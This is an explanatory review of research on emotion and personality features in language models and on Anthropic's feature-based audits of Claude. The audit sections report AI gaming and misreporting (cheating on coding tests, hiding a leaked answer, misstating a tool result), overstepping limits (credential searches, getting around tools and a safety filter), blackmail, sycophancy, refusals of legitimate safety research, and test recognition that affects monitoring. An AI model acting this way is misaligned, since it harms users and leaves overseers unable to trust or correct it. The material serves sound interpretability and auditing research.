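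This definition is very broad. At layer 9 of Gemma, the English emotion space contains 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 features, or about half. Many of these features probably respond to something else about the words, such as their spelling or part of speech. Running the same procedure on 260 names of tools and animals would show how many features it selects for words that don't name emotions.

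The researchers compared this space with two common psychological measures, valence (how pleasant something is) and arousal (how intense or agitating it is). Contentment and excitement both have positive valence, but excitement has higher arousal. A small neural network compressed each word's features to three numbers, and all three correlated significantly with human ratings of valence and arousal.

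This test is weaker than it seems, because the network was trained with each word's emotion label and so learned to group the words by emotion. Scattering 26 tight groups at random could easily produce a correlation of 0.1 or 0.2 with valence, and with more than 7,000 rated English words, even a correlation of 0.05 would count as highly significant.

A better test used the features to predict the ratings of words not used to train the predictor. The predictor did about as well with only the features shared by the English and Chinese emotion spaces as with the whole dictionary, and clearly worse with features outside both spaces. Valence was easier to predict than arousal. A predictor trained on words in either language also worked on words in the other, though less accurately than within one language.

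The number of features doesn't explain the gap, since at layer 9 of Gemma 5,662 features belong to both spaces and 5,850 to neither. But the shared features all respond to single words, because the researchers chose them that way. Many of the others may activate only on whole sentences, in which case they could predict nothing about isolated words, emotional or not. Features shared by English and Chinese lists of tools would be a fairer comparison.

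To steer the models, Wu and colleagues selected the most distinctive features for each emotion, about 40 in Gemma and four in Llama, and added up their directions. They then asked for sentences containing neutral words such as "conduct". For all six emotions tested, a separate classifier gave the intended emotion a higher score as the steering grew stronger. They had tuned the choice of features separately for each emotion, which makes a good result more likely.

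Steering could also make Gemma answer open questions in a mood that didn't fit them. When steered towards anger, it responded to a moving painting with "This isn't art, it's an insult!" Steering towards subtler emotions was less reliable. In one Chinese example, the researchers steered Gemma towards confusion while it spoke as a scientist receiving a Nobel Prize, but it described overwhelming loneliness instead.

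### Why models miss disgust and surprise

The ratings show what the features respond to, but not whether a model uses them to infer how somebody feels. Shu and colleagues tested this by giving models a short text followed by "the emotion implied is:" and comparing the scores of six possible answers. The correct answer was the emotion the writer had reported feeling, rather than an outsider's guess.

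The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of "disgust" answers that are right) with recall *R* (the share of disgust texts that the model identifies):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The score runs from 0 to 1. Averaged over the seven models, it was between 0.73 and 0.82 for fear, joy and sadness, but only 0.42 for disgust and 0.32 for surprise.

To find the features behind the answers, Shu and colleagues narrowed down each dictionary in four steps:

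1. They kept the features most active for each emotion at the last token before the answer.
2. They set each of these to zero and measured the change in the logit of each of the six emotion words.
3. They discarded features that affected all six about equally.
4. From the rest, they kept the smallest group whose joint removal had nearly the full effect.

The third step uses entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. Let *w*ᵢₑ be the effect of feature *i* on emotion *e*. The share of its total effect that falls on that emotion, and its entropy, are

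$$p_{ie} = \frac{|w_{ie}|}{\sum_{e'}|w_{ie'}|} \qquad\qquad H_i = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_e p_{ie}\ln p_{ie}$$

A feature that affects all six words equally has an entropy of 1. One with 90% of its effect on "fear" and 2% on each of the others has an entropy of about 0.27, so it would count as a fear feature.

About 250 features per model remained, spread over many layers. Emotions differed greatly in how many features they had and how much each one mattered.

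| Emotion | Average number of features | Average effect of one feature on the emotion's logit |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 34 | 1.10 |
| Fear | 34 | 1.04 |
| Anger | 40 | 0.56 |
| Joy | 56 | 0.51 |
| Sadness | 56 | 0.38 |
| Disgust | 72 | 0.28 |

Disgust depends on many weak features, some of which it shares with anger. On average, 12% of the features that belong to either emotion belong to both, the largest overlap of any pair. The two sets also tend to be active on the same texts, with a correlation of 0.48. When the researchers copied the activity of the disgust features from a disgust text into a text about another emotion, the model often output "anger".

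In some models, disgust also divides into physical revulsion at contamination and disapproval of people's conduct. The second kind is close to anger in ordinary life too. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who reports disgust may also be angry, so the overlap could partly reflect what the writers felt rather than a defect in the model.

They explain the models' errors by how the features are organised. This explanation fits disgust well, but weak features can't be the reason the models miss surprise, which has features as few and as strong as those for fear. The models seem to miss surprise because its features are also active for other emotions, especially joy. Amplifying these features made the models worse at recognising nearly every emotion, because they began to answer "surprise" instead of the correct emotion. Amplifying the disgust features raised the F1 score for disgust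 from about 0.4 to 0.6 and did little harm to recognition of the other emotions.

The researchers then trained one multiplier for each feature, leaving the model's weights unchanged. This raised average F1 from 0.60 to 0.70. When they excluded texts containing words or word pairs that gave the emotion away, the training still raised it from 0.54 to 0.65, so the features do more than detect obvious vocabulary.

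The main weakness is that every experiment ends with the model naming an emotion. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of correct answers, while removing those in the last layers changed up to about 80%. Some of the late features may only prepare the word "fear" for output. A useful experiment would test whether the same features matter when the model continues a story and has to predict what a frightened person does next.

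### Steering personality traits

Courtis and Hu studied personality rather than passing emotions, using the standard Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They had the model write status updates showing high or low levels of each trait, and selected the features whose activity differed most between the high and low updates. They then searched for the number of features and steering strength that best expressed the trait without lowering the model's score on a general knowledge test.

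Two language models, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, and a group of people judged pairs of journal entries, one steered and one ordinary, and chose the one that showed more of the trait. A result counted as correct if the judges chose the steered entry more than 80% of the time, so 50% in the table below means that half of the results met this threshold, not that the judges were guessing.

| Trait | Correct according to language models | Correct according to people |
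|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

The high score for conscientiousness may be due largely to subject matter. The researchers' example of steered text describes sitting with a cup of coffee, staring at "spreadsheets and spreadsheets", and the trait description they gave the judges includes "work-related experiences". A feature for office work could therefore score highly without representing a conscientious person. Asking for diary entries that are all about the same beach holiday would make the trait harder to confuse with the topic.

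Courtis and Hu suggest that openness failed because language models already write in an open, curious way. Openness also needed the most trait-strengthening features, 25 compared with nine for extraversion, and they took this as a sign that it is spread widely through the model. But 25 was the upper limit of their initial search, so the best number may be higher.

Strong steering made the text incoherent, and the researchers did not measure how steering one trait affected the other four. They caution that the model may produce language associated with a trait without having the trait in the psychological sense. The results are good evidence that a few dozen features can change the impression a text gives of its writer, but weaker evidence that the model represents the five traits as psychologists define them.

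### How Anthropic built its emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues listed 171 emotion words and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each word, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a delayed flight or a friend moving away. They told Claude not to use the emotion's name or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through actions, sensations and dialogue.

The researchers averaged the model's activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let **m**ₑ be the average over all the stories for emotion *e*. The emotion vector is the difference between that average and the average across all emotions:

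$$\mathbf{v}_e = \mathbf{m}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\mathbf{m}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories share, such as being short fiction. The researchers also removed the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, since these likely reflect things other than emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues made an emotion vector for each of the 171 words on a list, whereas a dictionary's features don't come from a list of words. The number 171 is therefore not a count of the emotions that Claude represents. The list includes "afraid", "scared" and "frightened", for example, which hardly need three separate representations. The researchers say their method could produce vectors for many other concepts, including ones that scarcely apply to a language model, such as hunger.

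The vectors respond to emotion in text that Claude did not write for the purpose. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. Changing the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount, made the "terrified" vector more active in later layers. The user is equally cheerful in both versions, so the vector seems to track the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood.

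The researchers found the directions along which the 171 emotion vectors differ most. The first accounted for 26% of the variation and the second for 15%. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, position along the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81, and position along the second correlated with arousal at 0.66. The match is more convincing than the one for the three-number map of Gemma's features because the method for finding these directions uses no emotion labels.

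### Whose emotion the vectors represent

When someone tells Claude about losing a job, an active "sad" vector could represent the user's sadness or the tone of the coming reply. Sofroniew and colleagues separated these with eight prompts in which the user's mood should differ from Claude's, such as one from a user who cheerfully plans to drive all night without sleep. The vectors' activity at the end of the user's message correlated at only 0.11 with their activity on the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply. Activity on the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (correlation 0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

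The same vectors therefore describe the user while the model reads the user's words and the assistant while the model prepares to answer. To test whether the assistant also has its own vectors, the researchers had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They built four sets of vectors, two for the human's emotions and two for the assistant's, with one of each pair taken from the human's turns and the other from the assistant's turns.

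The sets of emotion vectors grouped by role in the conversation, not by identity. The vectors for the human's emotion while the human speaks closely resembled those for the assistant's emotion while the assistant speaks. The emotions of whoever was not speaking had a second set of directions, nearly at right angles to the first. Replacing the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2" gave almost the same vectors. Claude apparently tracks the present speaker and the other speaker, and the assistant is one of the characters who can fill either role.

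The vectors also don't record a lasting mood. If a text mentions an anxious person and then a calm one, the vector for each person's emotion becomes active again when the text returns to that person. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that represents a speaker's emotion throughout, even when the speaker hides it or talks about something else. The best one they found did well on held-out dialogues, but the ordinary text that activated it most had little emotional content, so it probably reflected quirks of the training examples.

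This method could miss some forms of persistent mood, and the researchers say they can't rule out vectors specific to the assistant. But the result is consistent with the experiment that used questions about Claude itself, where general concepts also seemed enough to explain most of the active features.

### Effects on behaviour

Emotion vectors also influence what Claude does. In one scenario, Claude is a company's email assistant and learns that an executive who is about to replace it is having an affair. In another, it has to write a function that adds up a list of numbers, but the tests require an impossible speed. Claude can admit that the requirement is impossible or cheat with a shortcut that works only on the kinds of lists in the tests. Sofroniew and colleagues added or subtracted the "desperate" and "calm" vectors, scaled to 5% of the typical length of the model's activations.

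| Steering | Runs with blackmail | Runs with cheating on the coding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

This is much gentler than clamping a feature to several times its maximum, and the two vectors have opposite effects, so the results are unlikely to come simply from disrupting the model. A general good or bad mood doesn't explain them either, because adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail. In unsteered runs on six versions of the blackmail prompt, the versions with higher "desperate" vector activity also tended to produce more blackmail, although six prompts are too few to establish much.

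The blackmail results come from an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not blackmail anybody. Claude could behave badly without sounding emotional. In one coding run, steering towards "desperate" led it to cheat while its written reasoning stayed composed. Subtracting "calm" led to outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT."

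Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher. With "loving" added, Claude told a user who believed that their paintings predicted disasters that this was "a profound gift". Forcing up the feature for sycophantic praise had made Claude 3 Sonnet flatter people. This experiment suggests that affection can produce a similar fault without any concept of flattery, so an audit that monitored only flattery features might miss it.

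Sofroniew and colleagues call these effects "functional emotions", meaning that the model behaves somewhat as a person with that emotion would. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) questions even the comparison with human emotion. In people, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation, while Claude's vectors change the output without that wider reorganisation. The paper also contrasts Claude's consistent vector for each emotion with the variable brain patterns that neuroscientists find for the same human emotion. Part of that consistency comes from the method, because averaging over 1,200 stories produces a single vector however much the stories vary.

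### Where features and vectors agree

Studies using either method found that models represent many emotions, that similar emotions have similar representations, and that changing these representations changes the output. They also traced the representations to general training on text. Shu and colleagues found emotion features in base models as well as chat models. In Claude, emotion vector activations just before a reply had a correlation of 0.83 between the base model and the finished one on neutral prompts, and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. Training as an assistant mostly adjusted existing representations, making gloomy and reflective emotions more active and exuberant or spiteful ones less active.

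Shu and colleagues also come closest to directly comparing the methods. They built a vector for each emotion by averaging activations, trained a multiplier for each vector, and compared the vectors with their features. On their main dataset, the features did better, with an average F1 of 0.70 against about 0.66. But on one of two outside datasets, the vectors did better in five of the seven models and equally well in another. In some models, the vectors did more damage than the features did to the ability to predict ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues had suggested that simple vectors might match features if researchers built them from enough examples, and this seems roughly right for recognising emotions.

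The dictionary studies provide much less evidence about whose emotion a feature represents. Wu and colleagues used isolated words, which have no speaker, and Shu and colleagues used texts where the correct answer was the writer's emotion. Their features may differ between speakers as Claude's vectors do, but testing this would require running them on dialogues between people in different moods.

The layers at which emotion is clearest also depend on the task. A classifier using the smaller Gemma dictionaries sorted English words into the 26 emotions with 68% accuracy at layer 9 but only 39% at layer 31. Shu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with emotion features mattering more in later layers. This is probably because their prompts required the model to name an emotion, so late layers had to represent the answer, whereas a model processing an isolated word does not need to retain the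 word's emotional associations in late layers.

### Human ratings and the statistics of language

A match with human ratings may show only that a model has learned how people use words. People rate "funeral" as unpleasant, and writers use it near "grief" and "sorrow". A program that only counted which words occur together would group these words, far from "wedding" and "delight", without inferring how anyone feels.

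Sofroniew and colleagues themselves suspect that a simple embedding model, which converts text into numbers that reflect how words are used, might show a similar arrangement of emotions. They therefore treat the match with valence and arousal as a check that their vectors are sensible, not as a discovery about Claude. This possibility is a more serious problem for Wu and colleagues, who rely much more heavily on the ratings but compare their features only with other features from the same dictionary. To show that these features capture something extra, Wu and colleagues would have to show that they predict the ratings more accurately than simple word embeddings do.

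Success across two languages doesn't remove the difficulty. English and Chinese writers both connect funerals with grief, and a model trained on both languages can give a word and its translation many of the same features. The human ratings also measure more than feeling, since the raters saw only isolated words and presumably judged them partly by how people use them.

Other results are harder to explain by word associations. The two Tylenol prompts differ by only one digit, so the "terrified" vector must reflect how the number combines with the rest of the sentence. Word associations also don't explain why the same conversation activates one set of directions for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's, or why adding the "desperate" vector leads to cheating. These results are better evidence that a model represents people's states of mind, even though it learned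 about them only from text.

A model trained only on chemistry texts would probably separate "toxic" and "corrosive" from "pure" and "stable", and people would probably rate the first pair as less pleasant. Its features might therefore predict human ratings of pleasantness fairly well even if its training text never mentioned people, so such a match could easily be misleading. A better test would use a short dialogue between a frightened speaker and a calm one, because distinguishing pleasant from unpleasant words would not be enough to identify who feels what.

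## Features observed in audits of deployed models

Since 2025, Anthropic has used feature dictionaries to look for hidden problems in its new models and has reported the results in system cards, which describe each model's safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes what the company believes was the first audit of a leading model's internal activity. The cards are more recent than the 2024 catalogues, and many of the features they describe were active while Claude was working on a task, not just reading film dialogue or forum comments. Anthropic has not released the dictionaries, so outsiders can't look up other features or test the labels on new text.

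### How an audit works

Researchers make a dictionary partway through the model's training as an assistant. They run the model on test scenarios, or collect transcripts of its work, and record how active each feature is. They rank the features, for example by how much their average activation changed during training. They then label the top features and sometimes steer the model with them, much as Templeton and colleagues did with Claude 3 Sonnet.

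For Claude Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use when it was announced in 2026, Anthropic automated much of this. Researchers chose features in advance for concepts such as deception, distress and cheating. For each feature *i*, they found the highest activation at any token *t* in a transcript:

$$M_i = \max_t f_i(\mathbf{x}_t)$$

The auditors flagged a transcript if any feature's value was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. This rule flags many harmless transcripts. With 50 features that vary independently, for instance, an ordinary transcript would have a 39% chance of at least one flag (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and removed those where the model was only reading about a concept or writing fiction. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

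This filtering partly solves the problem with the sycophantic praise feature, whose published examples show only what Claude recognises in other people's words. But it relies on another Claude model to judge which activations are interesting. Anthropic also describes only a few of the many flagged episodes and doesn't say how many proved harmless, so readers can't tell how often a worrying label indicates worrying behaviour.

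### An audit with a known answer

In most audits, nobody knows what there is to find, so it is hard to tell whether an auditing method works. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by giving a model a hidden aim. They trained it on documents about invented flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One such flaw was giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it began to exploit others that they had never rewarded.

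Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim, and three discovered it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. Features helped connect the model's odd answers with training documents about reward models. The successful teams also searched the training data directly and used prompts designed to make the model reveal its aim.

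The experiment shows that an audit can uncover a hidden aim, but it does not show that features alone would be enough. It was also a favourable case for features, because the training documents discussed the flaws explicitly. An aim that a model learned only through rewards, rather than from documents describing it, might not activate any feature with such an informative label.

### Recognising a test

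Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to recognise tests affected the blackmail experiments and is also visible in its features. Anthropic compared early and final versions of the model and found that four features had become noticeably more active on scenarios that tempt Claude to misbehave.

| Feature | Evidence for the label |
|---|---|
| Fake or suspicious content (462980) | Active on false statements and invented terms; promotes "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious" |
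| Fictional content and entities (1016802) | Promotes "fictional" |
| Machine-generated text (528235) | Active on boilerplate, nonsense and text that seems artificial; promotes "lorem", from standard placeholder text |
| Rationalism and AI safety (909609) | Active on discussions of AI safety and on websites such as LessWrong; promotes "AI" and "Reddit" |

Claude seems to represent a test through general concepts of fakery and fiction, as none of these features is specific to being tested. Claude 3 Sonnet may similarly have applied general concepts of AI to itself. On the main set of scenarios, the researchers measured only the prompts, so the increase there can't simply reflect Claude writing that it suspects a test. The scenarios resembled some that Anthropic had used in training, which may have helped Claude learn to recognise them.

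The full ranking is less striking than the table, because only two of the four features were among the ten that increased most on the main set. Others in the top ten concerned word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in data files. Anthropic wrote the labels of the four features by hand, while a language model labelled most of the others.

Steering provides stronger evidence. In 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, the unsteered model mentioned more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. The researchers then suppressed 14 directions, one at a time. Ten were features, including the four above, and four were simple vectors made from contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional".

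Suppressing any of the 14 features made Claude mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave in up to 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features equally strongly had less effect on how often Claude mentioned tests and never caused misbehaviour, so disruption alone probably doesn't explain these results. The effect varied by scenario, and Claude never misbehaved under any of the steering conditions when the temptation involved financial crime.

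Anthropic concludes that Claude behaves well in tests partly, but not only, because it recognises them. Even with these directions suppressed, the final model misbehaved less often than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the same scenarios.

Another possibility is that suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" feature makes Claude less wary in general. The most common failure after steering was going along with harmful instructions, which a less suspicious model might do whether or not it thought the situation was real. This explanation fits less well with one example in which Claude, with the feature suppressed, trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" while acknowledging that this broke the rules. To separate the two explanations, researchers could suppress the feature while Claude sorts real emails into honest and fraudulent ones. If Claude became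 worse at spotting fraud, the feature would be affecting more than its recognition of tests.

The features were also poor predictors of Claude's behaviour without steering. The researchers examined 1,000 runs of an earlier version. In those where Claude did not mention a test, the activations of the four features were only slightly better than chance at separating good behaviour from bad.

In the same comparison, when Claude was asked for its opinions of itself, humans and society, the activation of a feature for AI self-reflection (130244) fell more during training than that of any other feature. Anthropic suggests that training may have made Claude less inclined to answer such questions reflectively. If so, a developer can change how active a model's self-related features are without removing text about AI from its original training data.

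### Panic during repeated self-correction

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports features for panic and frustration during reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks. Claude sometimes kept switching between two answers, a behaviour Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". The correct answer to one geometry problem was 24, but training had mistakenly rewarded 48. Claude repeatedly calculated 24 but wrote 48. It exclaimed "AAGGH", suggested that a demon had possessed it, and finally answered 48.

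A feature for panic and anxiety was active in such cases. A feature for people making fun of their own slips and typos was also active in many of them, and a feature for frustration was active in some. The frustration feature also activated when Claude was stuck on an integral and complained that every approach led back to the same equation.

The panic feature was active on "AAGGH" and also during many other long stretches of reasoning without any expressed distress. Recognising panicked writing, whoever wrote it, could explain only the activity on "AAGGH". Claude may have had some internal counterpart of anxiety that it did not put into words. Alternatively, the label may be too narrow, and the feature may also respond to something less emotional, such as urgency or repeated failure. Outsiders would need to see more of the activating texts to choose between these interpretations.

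Anthropic estimates that the panic feature was active for relevant reasons in about 0.5% of training episodes. The feature was also active in cases other than answer thrashing, so this figure does not measure how common answer thrashing was. The company did not see this kind of distress in ordinary trial use and does not expect it to be common outside training.

The researchers also reported no steering test of the panic feature, so it may have contributed to the switching or only reacted to it. They did trace the wrong answer to a feature for saying "48" that was active while Claude was still reading the problem. Claude had apparently memorised the incorrect answer, which is enough to explain the conflict without the panic feature. Suppressing the panic feature before the first mistake would test whether the feature makes the switching worse.

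### Deception features and their timing

Another case from Claude Opus 4.6 shows how a feature's label can suggest the wrong motive. A tool gave Claude 492, an incorrect answer to a maths problem, but Claude reported that it had returned 491, the correct answer. Features for deception were active, so the researchers investigated whether Claude meant to mislead the user.

Anthropic traced which parts of the model had produced the answer. Claude had already worked out 491 while reading the problem, and this result outweighed the number from the tool. Anthropic therefore found no sign that Claude intended to deceive when it misreported the tool's result. However, deception features became active after Claude had written 491. When the researchers let the model write the user's next message, a technique that Marks and colleagues also discuss, it asked whether the output was really 491. Claude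 seems to have registered that its statement was misleading only after making it.

Claude Opus 4.6 refused some legitimate requests for help with AI safety research, and the timing of feature activity helps to explain why. In one case, a user asked for a program to make safety tests look more realistic. Features for harmful requests and deception became active on the user's message, before Claude began its reply, so they are better evidence of how Claude classified the request than of any plan to deceive the user. When Claude gave a confusing reason for refusing, the researchers found no additional features for concealment or false excuses.

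An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian when a user wrote in English that their mother was asleep in the next room while they drank vodka. According to Anthropic, a feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the message mentioned vodka. The model apparently inferred the user's native language from the way they wrote. General features, such as this one for Russia, can therefore help to represent an unknown user.

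### Guilt and rule-breaking

Several of the features Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos Preview were active while the model broke rules or worked around restrictions. These examples come from early versions of the model, and the company says the final version showed the most destructive behaviour much less often.

| What Claude did | Features that were active |
|---|---|
| Searched the computer for files about how its task would be scored | Strategic manipulation |
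| Opened an application menu to run commands that its tools did not provide | Stealthy investigation; bypassing security |
| Emptied files because a fault had left it without a tool to delete them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |
| Searched a running program's memory for passwords and similar credentials | Unsafe and risky code; persistence after failure |

The guilt feature is the easiest to overinterpret because its label suggests remorse. Emptying a file is a common workaround, and Claude's method produced a valid solution. The feature may only respond to an action's resemblance to breaking a rule. Even then, Anthropic worries that rewarding the action could teach Claude to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

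In a steering experiment on the search for credentials, both suppressing and amplifying the "unsafe and risky code" feature reduced the behaviour. With the feature suppressed, Claude did not consider searching the memory and tried ordinary methods instead. With it amplified, Claude often called the task unsafe and refused to continue. In some other scenarios, moderate amplification increased misbehaviour, while stronger amplification caused refusals.

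Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a sense that it is wrong. A small increase in the feature's activation may make the action more salient, while a larger one triggers a refusal. An auditor who sees the feature active during a harmful act therefore can't tell whether it is making the act more or less likely. Removing the feature might also make the model less cautious.

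In another episode, Claude had instructions not to read certain database records that contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information became strongly active once it saw the answer. Claude then submitted the leaked number and widened the stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning already revealed this cover-up, so the features were most informative about the search, which they suggest was an accident.

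### Activation verbalisers

Anthropic now often supplements dictionaries with an activation verbaliser, a copy of the model trained to describe activations in words. The verbaliser takes the activations for one token and writes a short passage about their content. Anthropic used this method for Claude Opus 4.6, when it was called an "activation oracle", and for Claude Mythos Preview under the current name.

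A verbaliser can express relationships that a list of features leaves out. In one episode, a safety filter stopped Claude from writing a dangerous permission setting into a program, and Claude planned to leave a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, which indicated that Claude was getting around a check. But the verbaliser's description included "deferring the flag to the user is the right call", which suggested that Claude considered this legitimate. Such a description addresses Chalmers's objection that a set of active concepts does not reveal what the model represents about them.

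A verbaliser's explanation can be fluent but wrong. Anthropic warns that verbalisers may invent details, and it trusts ideas more when they recur across several tokens. Because a verbaliser is itself a language model, it may also fill gaps with whatever would usually fit the situation.

In simulated safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview, verbaliser descriptions and the model's own words together indicated that it recognised the test in 7.6% of its turns, usually without mentioning it. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work, the verbaliser descriptions showed signs that the model suspected a test in seven turns, or roughly 0.3%. The model therefore does not appear to suspect a test all the time. However, a simpler detector, made from contrasting prompts, agreed only weakly with the verbaliser about which turns showed suspicion, so the exact rates are uncertain.

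In later system cards, Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos 5 takes reckless actions, its internal activity indicates awareness that they are transgressive. Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use.

Verbalisers have replaced dictionaries for some interpretation, but dictionaries are still useful. A feature's activation is a number computed the same way on every transcript, so researchers can track it through training. They can also steer the model with the feature's direction. A verbaliser's text is easier to understand, but another model or a person has to grade it before researchers can quantify it.

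## How complete and reliable the catalogues are

A feature's activation is useful evidence only if the dictionary covers enough of the model and the label describes what the feature responds to. Researchers have tested both, mostly on small public models. They found that dictionaries have large gaps and that features often change when researchers retrain the dictionary.

### How much the Claude dictionaries cover

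The three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries use fewer than 300 features on a typical token and leave up to 35% of the variance in the model's activations unexplained. This percentage doesn't measure how much the unexplained part matters, because a direction that accounts for little variance can still determine the model's answer.

A dictionary's size also overstates how many working features it has. Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 2% of features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Some of these features may be rare rather than dead. A feature that is active on average once in 20 million tokens would have about a 60% chance of never being active in the sample.

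To measure how well the dictionaries cover particular topics, the researchers took families of related concepts and searched for a feature for each member:

1. They gave Claude a phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five most active features on the last token.
2. Claude 3 Sonnet described what each of the five responds to.
3. A person judged whether any of the descriptions singled out the concept.

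The standard was strict. A description of mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman did not count, while one that said "especially" Feynman just passed.

Claude can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but a search of the largest dictionary found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the search would miss any feature that ranked below fifth or had a vague description. Even so, Templeton and colleagues think their set of features is probably orders of magnitude short of complete. They estimate that finding all the features in every layer with current methods would take much more computing power than training Claude did.

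### How common a concept must be to have its own feature

Whether a concept has a feature depends largely on how often it appears in text. Templeton and colleagues studied 100–200 examples each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training text. Chemical elements mentioned often almost always had a feature, and rarely mentioned ones did not. The frequency cut-off was similar for all four categories.

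The cut-off also followed a simple rule. Let *N* be the size of the dictionary and δ the share of its features that are dead. A concept has an even chance of its own feature when its frequency per token is roughly

$$p_{1/2} \approx \frac{1}{N(1-\delta)}$$

The denominator is the number of alive features. In all three dictionaries, the measured cut-off was slightly lower than this formula gives.

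Templeton and colleagues suggest, as a speculation, that the rule comes from Zipf's law, a common pattern in which the *n*th most frequent item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the first. If *p*₁ is the frequency of the most common concept, then

$$p_n \approx \frac{p_1}{n}$$

Suppose a dictionary with *M* alive features covers the *M* most common concepts. The rarest of them has a frequency of about *p*₁/*M*, so a dictionary with ten times as many alive features reaches concepts that are ten times rarer. This explains why the cut-off is inversely proportional to *M*, but not why the measured cut-off is so close to 1/*M*.

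A concept is more likely than not to have its own feature if its frequency multiplied by the number of alive features is above 1. For a concept that appears once in 5 million tokens, this means a dictionary with more than 5 million alive features.

| Dictionary | Dead features | Alive features | Even chance for a concept that appears once in | Ratio for a concept that appears once in 5M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
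| 1M | 2% | 1.0M | 1.0M tokens | 0.2 |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7M | 2.7M tokens | 0.5 |
| 34M | 65% | 12M | 12M tokens | 2.3 |

Only the largest dictionary is likely to have a feature for this concept. The middle one comes close to the cut-off, especially since the real cut-off is slightly lower than the formula gives. To have a feature for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features, some 85 times as many as the largest one has.

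The rule is harder to apply to social concepts. The researchers estimated a concept's frequency by searching for a single word, which was unreliable even for the metal "lead" because the word is also a verb. Such a search cannot count descriptions of someone flattering a superior to get promoted, because those descriptions need not share any particular word.

It is also unclear whether a dictionary's features depend on how often concepts appear in the model's training text or in the dictionary's. Claude's training text closely resembled the dictionaries', so a concept that was rare in one was usually rare in the other. The researchers therefore couldn't tell whether Claude had no separate feature for a rarely mentioned element or the autoencoder had seen too few examples to find it. If the dictionary's training text determines which features it finds, a dictionary trained on novels would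 contain more features about people than one trained on computer code, even if both described the same model.

### Why a missing feature does not mean missing knowledge

The London boroughs show that a model can know about something for which the dictionary has no feature. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed the same thing in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by comparing dictionaries of different sizes for one layer of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model. The dictionary of 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure". The dictionary of 768 features has nothing similar, as its closest features have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the "make sure" feature. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so the difference comes from the dictionaries.

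Of the 1,536 features in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smaller one. When Leask and colleagues added such features to the smaller dictionary one at a time, its reconstructions tended to improve. The smaller dictionary had therefore left out some information entirely, rather than just describing it more coarsely.

Information about a concept can also be present without a dedicated feature, because several features together can specify it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out how many concepts this allows. If a dictionary has *d* features and each concept corresponds to a different combination of at most *k* of them, the number of concepts can't exceed

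$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\binom{d}{j}$$

Combinations of features can describe far more concepts than there are features. If each concept uses one or two features, 1,000 features can describe at most 500,500 concepts, 1,000 with single features and 499,500 with pairs. The real number would be smaller, since some pairs are never active together.

Finally, the missing information may be in the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, or in another layer. Templeton and colleagues suspect that models spread many features over several layers, and they say nobody yet knows how to solve this problem.

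### Specificity and sensitivity

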